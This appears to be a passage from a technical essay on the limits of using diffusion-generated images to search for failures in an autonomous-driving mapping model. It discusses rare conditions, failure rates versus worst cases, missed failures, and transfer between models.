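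Conditions that the dataset includes may still be rare. According to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), 700 of the 1,000 scenes are for training. At about 20 seconds each, they amount to less than four hours. If low sun on wet asphalt occurs in one of every 1,000 scenes, the chance that 700 independent scenes contain no example is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. The chance is higher for real recordings, which are not independent because many show the same streets on the same day.

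The gaps are especially serious because MapTR was also trained on nuScenes. If a condition is missing from the dataset, MapTR was not trained to handle it, and MagicDrive had no driving examples of it to learn from. The search therefore concentrates on conditions that MapTR was trained on, and may miss those in which it is most likely to fail.

MagicDrive may be able to render snow because it builds on Stable Diffusion, which learned from a far wider range of pictures than nuScenes offers. But it would still have no nuScenes examples of how snow covers lane markings in six matching camera views. The search also starts from a recorded photograph and redraws only part of it, so it could hardly turn a summer street into a snowy one.

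Diffusion models can miss many kinds of rare events even when researchers train them to generate such events. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car collide at a junction. Coverage, roughly the share of real failures that have a generated failure nearby, ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 across four situations, so in one of them the model missed more than half of the variety. These models generate short series of numbers rather than images, so the figures do not apply directly to MagicDrive. But there is even less reason to expect an image generator trained on ordinary footage to reproduce rare cases well.

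*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, lists limited generalisation to underrepresented data among the field's common challenges. More varied footage would reduce the problem, but someone would first have to record the rare conditions.

### Finding a failure does not show how often it occurs

Wang and colleagues write that the real threat is naturally occurring conditions that "reliably degrade" map perception. A search can show that such a condition exists in the generator's images, but not that it is common or that MapTR usually fails when it occurs.

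Distance in latent space does not measure probability. Shifting one entry of the code by 0.5 and shifting every entry by 0.5 both reach MIRAGE's limit, but the second gives a noise array that a random draw would almost never produce.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues approach the problem differently by sampling from a distribution of failures. In their simulation, a car crosses a junction while another vehicle approaches from one of four directions. The car receives the other vehicle's relative position and velocity 23 times, each time with random errors. Let e be the whole series of errors and s the initial traffic situation. The aim is to draw series from

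p(e | collision, s) ∝ P(collision | e, s) · p(e)

A series is therefore likely to appear if it often leads to a collision and is plausible as sensor noise. MIRAGE's loss has no term like p(e) to favour common conditions over rare ones.

To train the model, the researchers had it generate 256 series, simulated them and kept roughly the tenth in which the vehicles came closest. They retrained the model on these series and repeated the process with ever smaller distances. To measure the true collision rates, they also ran up to 707 million ordinary simulations per situation, over three weeks on a computer cluster.

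| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions in ordinary simulations | Collisions among the model's outputs (%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3 | 0.80 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| East | 1 in 10,800 | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The diffusion model produced collisions most easily in the situation where they are rarest and least easily where they are most common, so the share of successful attempts in a search is a poor guide to the real failure rate. The true rates in this study come from ordinary simulations, not from the diffusion model. They don't apply to actual traffic, because the researchers chose the noise level so that collisions would occur often enough to count.

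Ranking two systems by their worst case can give the opposite order from ranking them by failure rate. Suppose a street has eight boundaries and two mapping systems, A and B, miss the following numbers of them.

| Condition | Share of drives (%) | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no shadow | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow across the road | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Wet road | 9.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.1 | 8 | 2 |

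In 1,000 drives, A makes an error on one and B on 300. But B looks safer in a search for the worst condition, which finds that A loses all eight boundaries and B only two. A developer who relied on that search would choose B and get a car that misses boundaries far more often.

The worst case is still the right measure against an attacker who can create the condition at will, because it hardly matters how often the condition occurs naturally. It is also reason enough to investigate a fault. But to estimate risk in ordinary driving, a developer also needs to know how often each condition occurs. A generator cannot learn these frequencies from nuScenes, because the mix of conditions in a research dataset differs from the mix that a particular fleet will meet.

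### An unsuccessful search does not show that a street is safe

If MIRAGE finds no failure on a street, the latent neighbourhood may contain none. But a failure may lie just beyond the limit of 0.5, depend on a different noise array or need more than 30 rounds to find. The neighbourhood may also lack the condition that would cause a failure.

The junction study includes a search that missed existing failures. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues compared their model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell-shaped distribution to the most dangerous samples. When the other vehicle came from the south, this method ran for about 32 hours and generated no collisions, although the ordinary simulations had produced 1,028. A tester who relied on the cross-entropy method alone might have declared this situation safe.

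Test results depend on an attack's settings as well as its method. In Wang and Cullina's tests, AdvDiffEdit rarely succeeded at a low strength but almost always did at a higher one, so a tester who tried only the low strength would have thought the classifier was robust. LTA also fooled more classifiers the longer its search ran, up to 200 rounds, the longest run tested.

A search within a generator's images can also fail because those images are too restricted. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the images a generator can produce often include no successful attack close to the original photograph. They therefore add only the difference between two generated images to the photograph:

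x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

Here x is the photograph, z₀ its latent code and z the altered code. If the code does not change, x′ is the original photograph, so the re-rendering errors cancel out. This would also help MIRAGE, whose starting image already differs from the photograph. However, adding the difference between two renderings to a photograph may not produce a natural image.

Khine and colleagues also argue that their method can double the dimensions available to the search. Their proof gives only an upper limit, and it counts differences between all possible pairs of generated images. For one photograph, z₀ is fixed, so the formula shifts the generator's images without adding dimensions. The main benefit for a single attack is probably the exact starting point.

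A gradient-based search can also miss weaknesses. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds pixel values before they reach MapTR. Small changes then usually have no effect on the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not move from its starting point. MapTR would have the same weaknesses as before, but the search would find none. Testers can check for this by running a search that doesn't use gradients, or by trying images that caused failures before the change.

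Random sampling allows a stronger conclusion than a MIRAGE search that finds no failure. If 3,000 independent variants cause no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. At 16 seconds per variant, the time a MIRAGE round takes including its gradient, this would take about 13 hours on the same two GPUs. Ruling out a failure rate as low as 1 in 688,000 would take more than a year. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions from which the variants were drawn. The same calculation can't be applied to the 30 rounds of a MIRAGE search, because each round depends on the one before it. A certificate could cover a whole set of images, but current methods handle much smaller sets than MIRAGE's neighbourhood.

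Unsuccessful searches are still useful for comparing versions of one system. If the same search finds failures in 60 of 100 scenes before retraining and in 20 afterwards, the system has probably improved, provided its gradients are still informative. This is evidence of progress on failures the search can find, but it does not show that the remaining 80 scenes are safe.

### Results from one frame and one pair of models

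Wang and colleagues write that their approach "applies to any conditional diffusion generator and differentiable mapping head". The procedure may apply that widely, since it needs only a generator with suitable inputs and a model that supplies gradients. But the failures found with MagicDrive and MapTR may not occur with other models.

Tests on other mapping models would show whether they share MapTR's weakness. LTA gives some reason to expect that they do, since images made with ResNet-50 fooled eight other classifiers 89% of the time on average. But such transfer would not show that the images are realistic, because a generator artifact that causes MapTR to fail could also mislead other mapping models.

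A second generator could help separate these explanations. Researchers could copy the outline and position of a shadow that MIRAGE found, then use the other generator to render it in the same scene. If MapTR fails again, the shadow is a plausible cause. If MapTR maps the road correctly, the failure probably depended on details of MagicDrive's rendering. Repeating the whole search with another generator would be less informative, because it might find an unrelated failure.

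A single frame is also a weak basis for predicting what a moving car will do. A stronger test would search for one pattern that stays fixed to the road and causes errors throughout a sequence. This test would need a generator that keeps the pattern consistent over time as well as between cameras, and each round of the search would take longer.

### What would remain with a perfect generator?

An ideal generator could render any street in any weather as consistent video, and would produce only images that a camera could record. It would be free of unnatural decoder signals, drift, missing conditions, and disagreement between camera views or frames. Better training data and video models could bring real generators closer to this ideal.

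The limits on what a search can prove would remain even if the generated images were perfect. One failure would not show how often the model fails, and a search that found no failures could still have missed some. Tests on one mapping model would still be weak evidence about a different one. The risk of missing failures might even grow with a generator that can render more conditions, because the search would have a larger space to cover.

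Developers would also need to confirm that the generator is as good as it appears. They can compare its output with photographs of common conditions, but they most need a generator for rare ones, such as a road partly covered by melting snow at dusk, and they may have few or no photographs of those.
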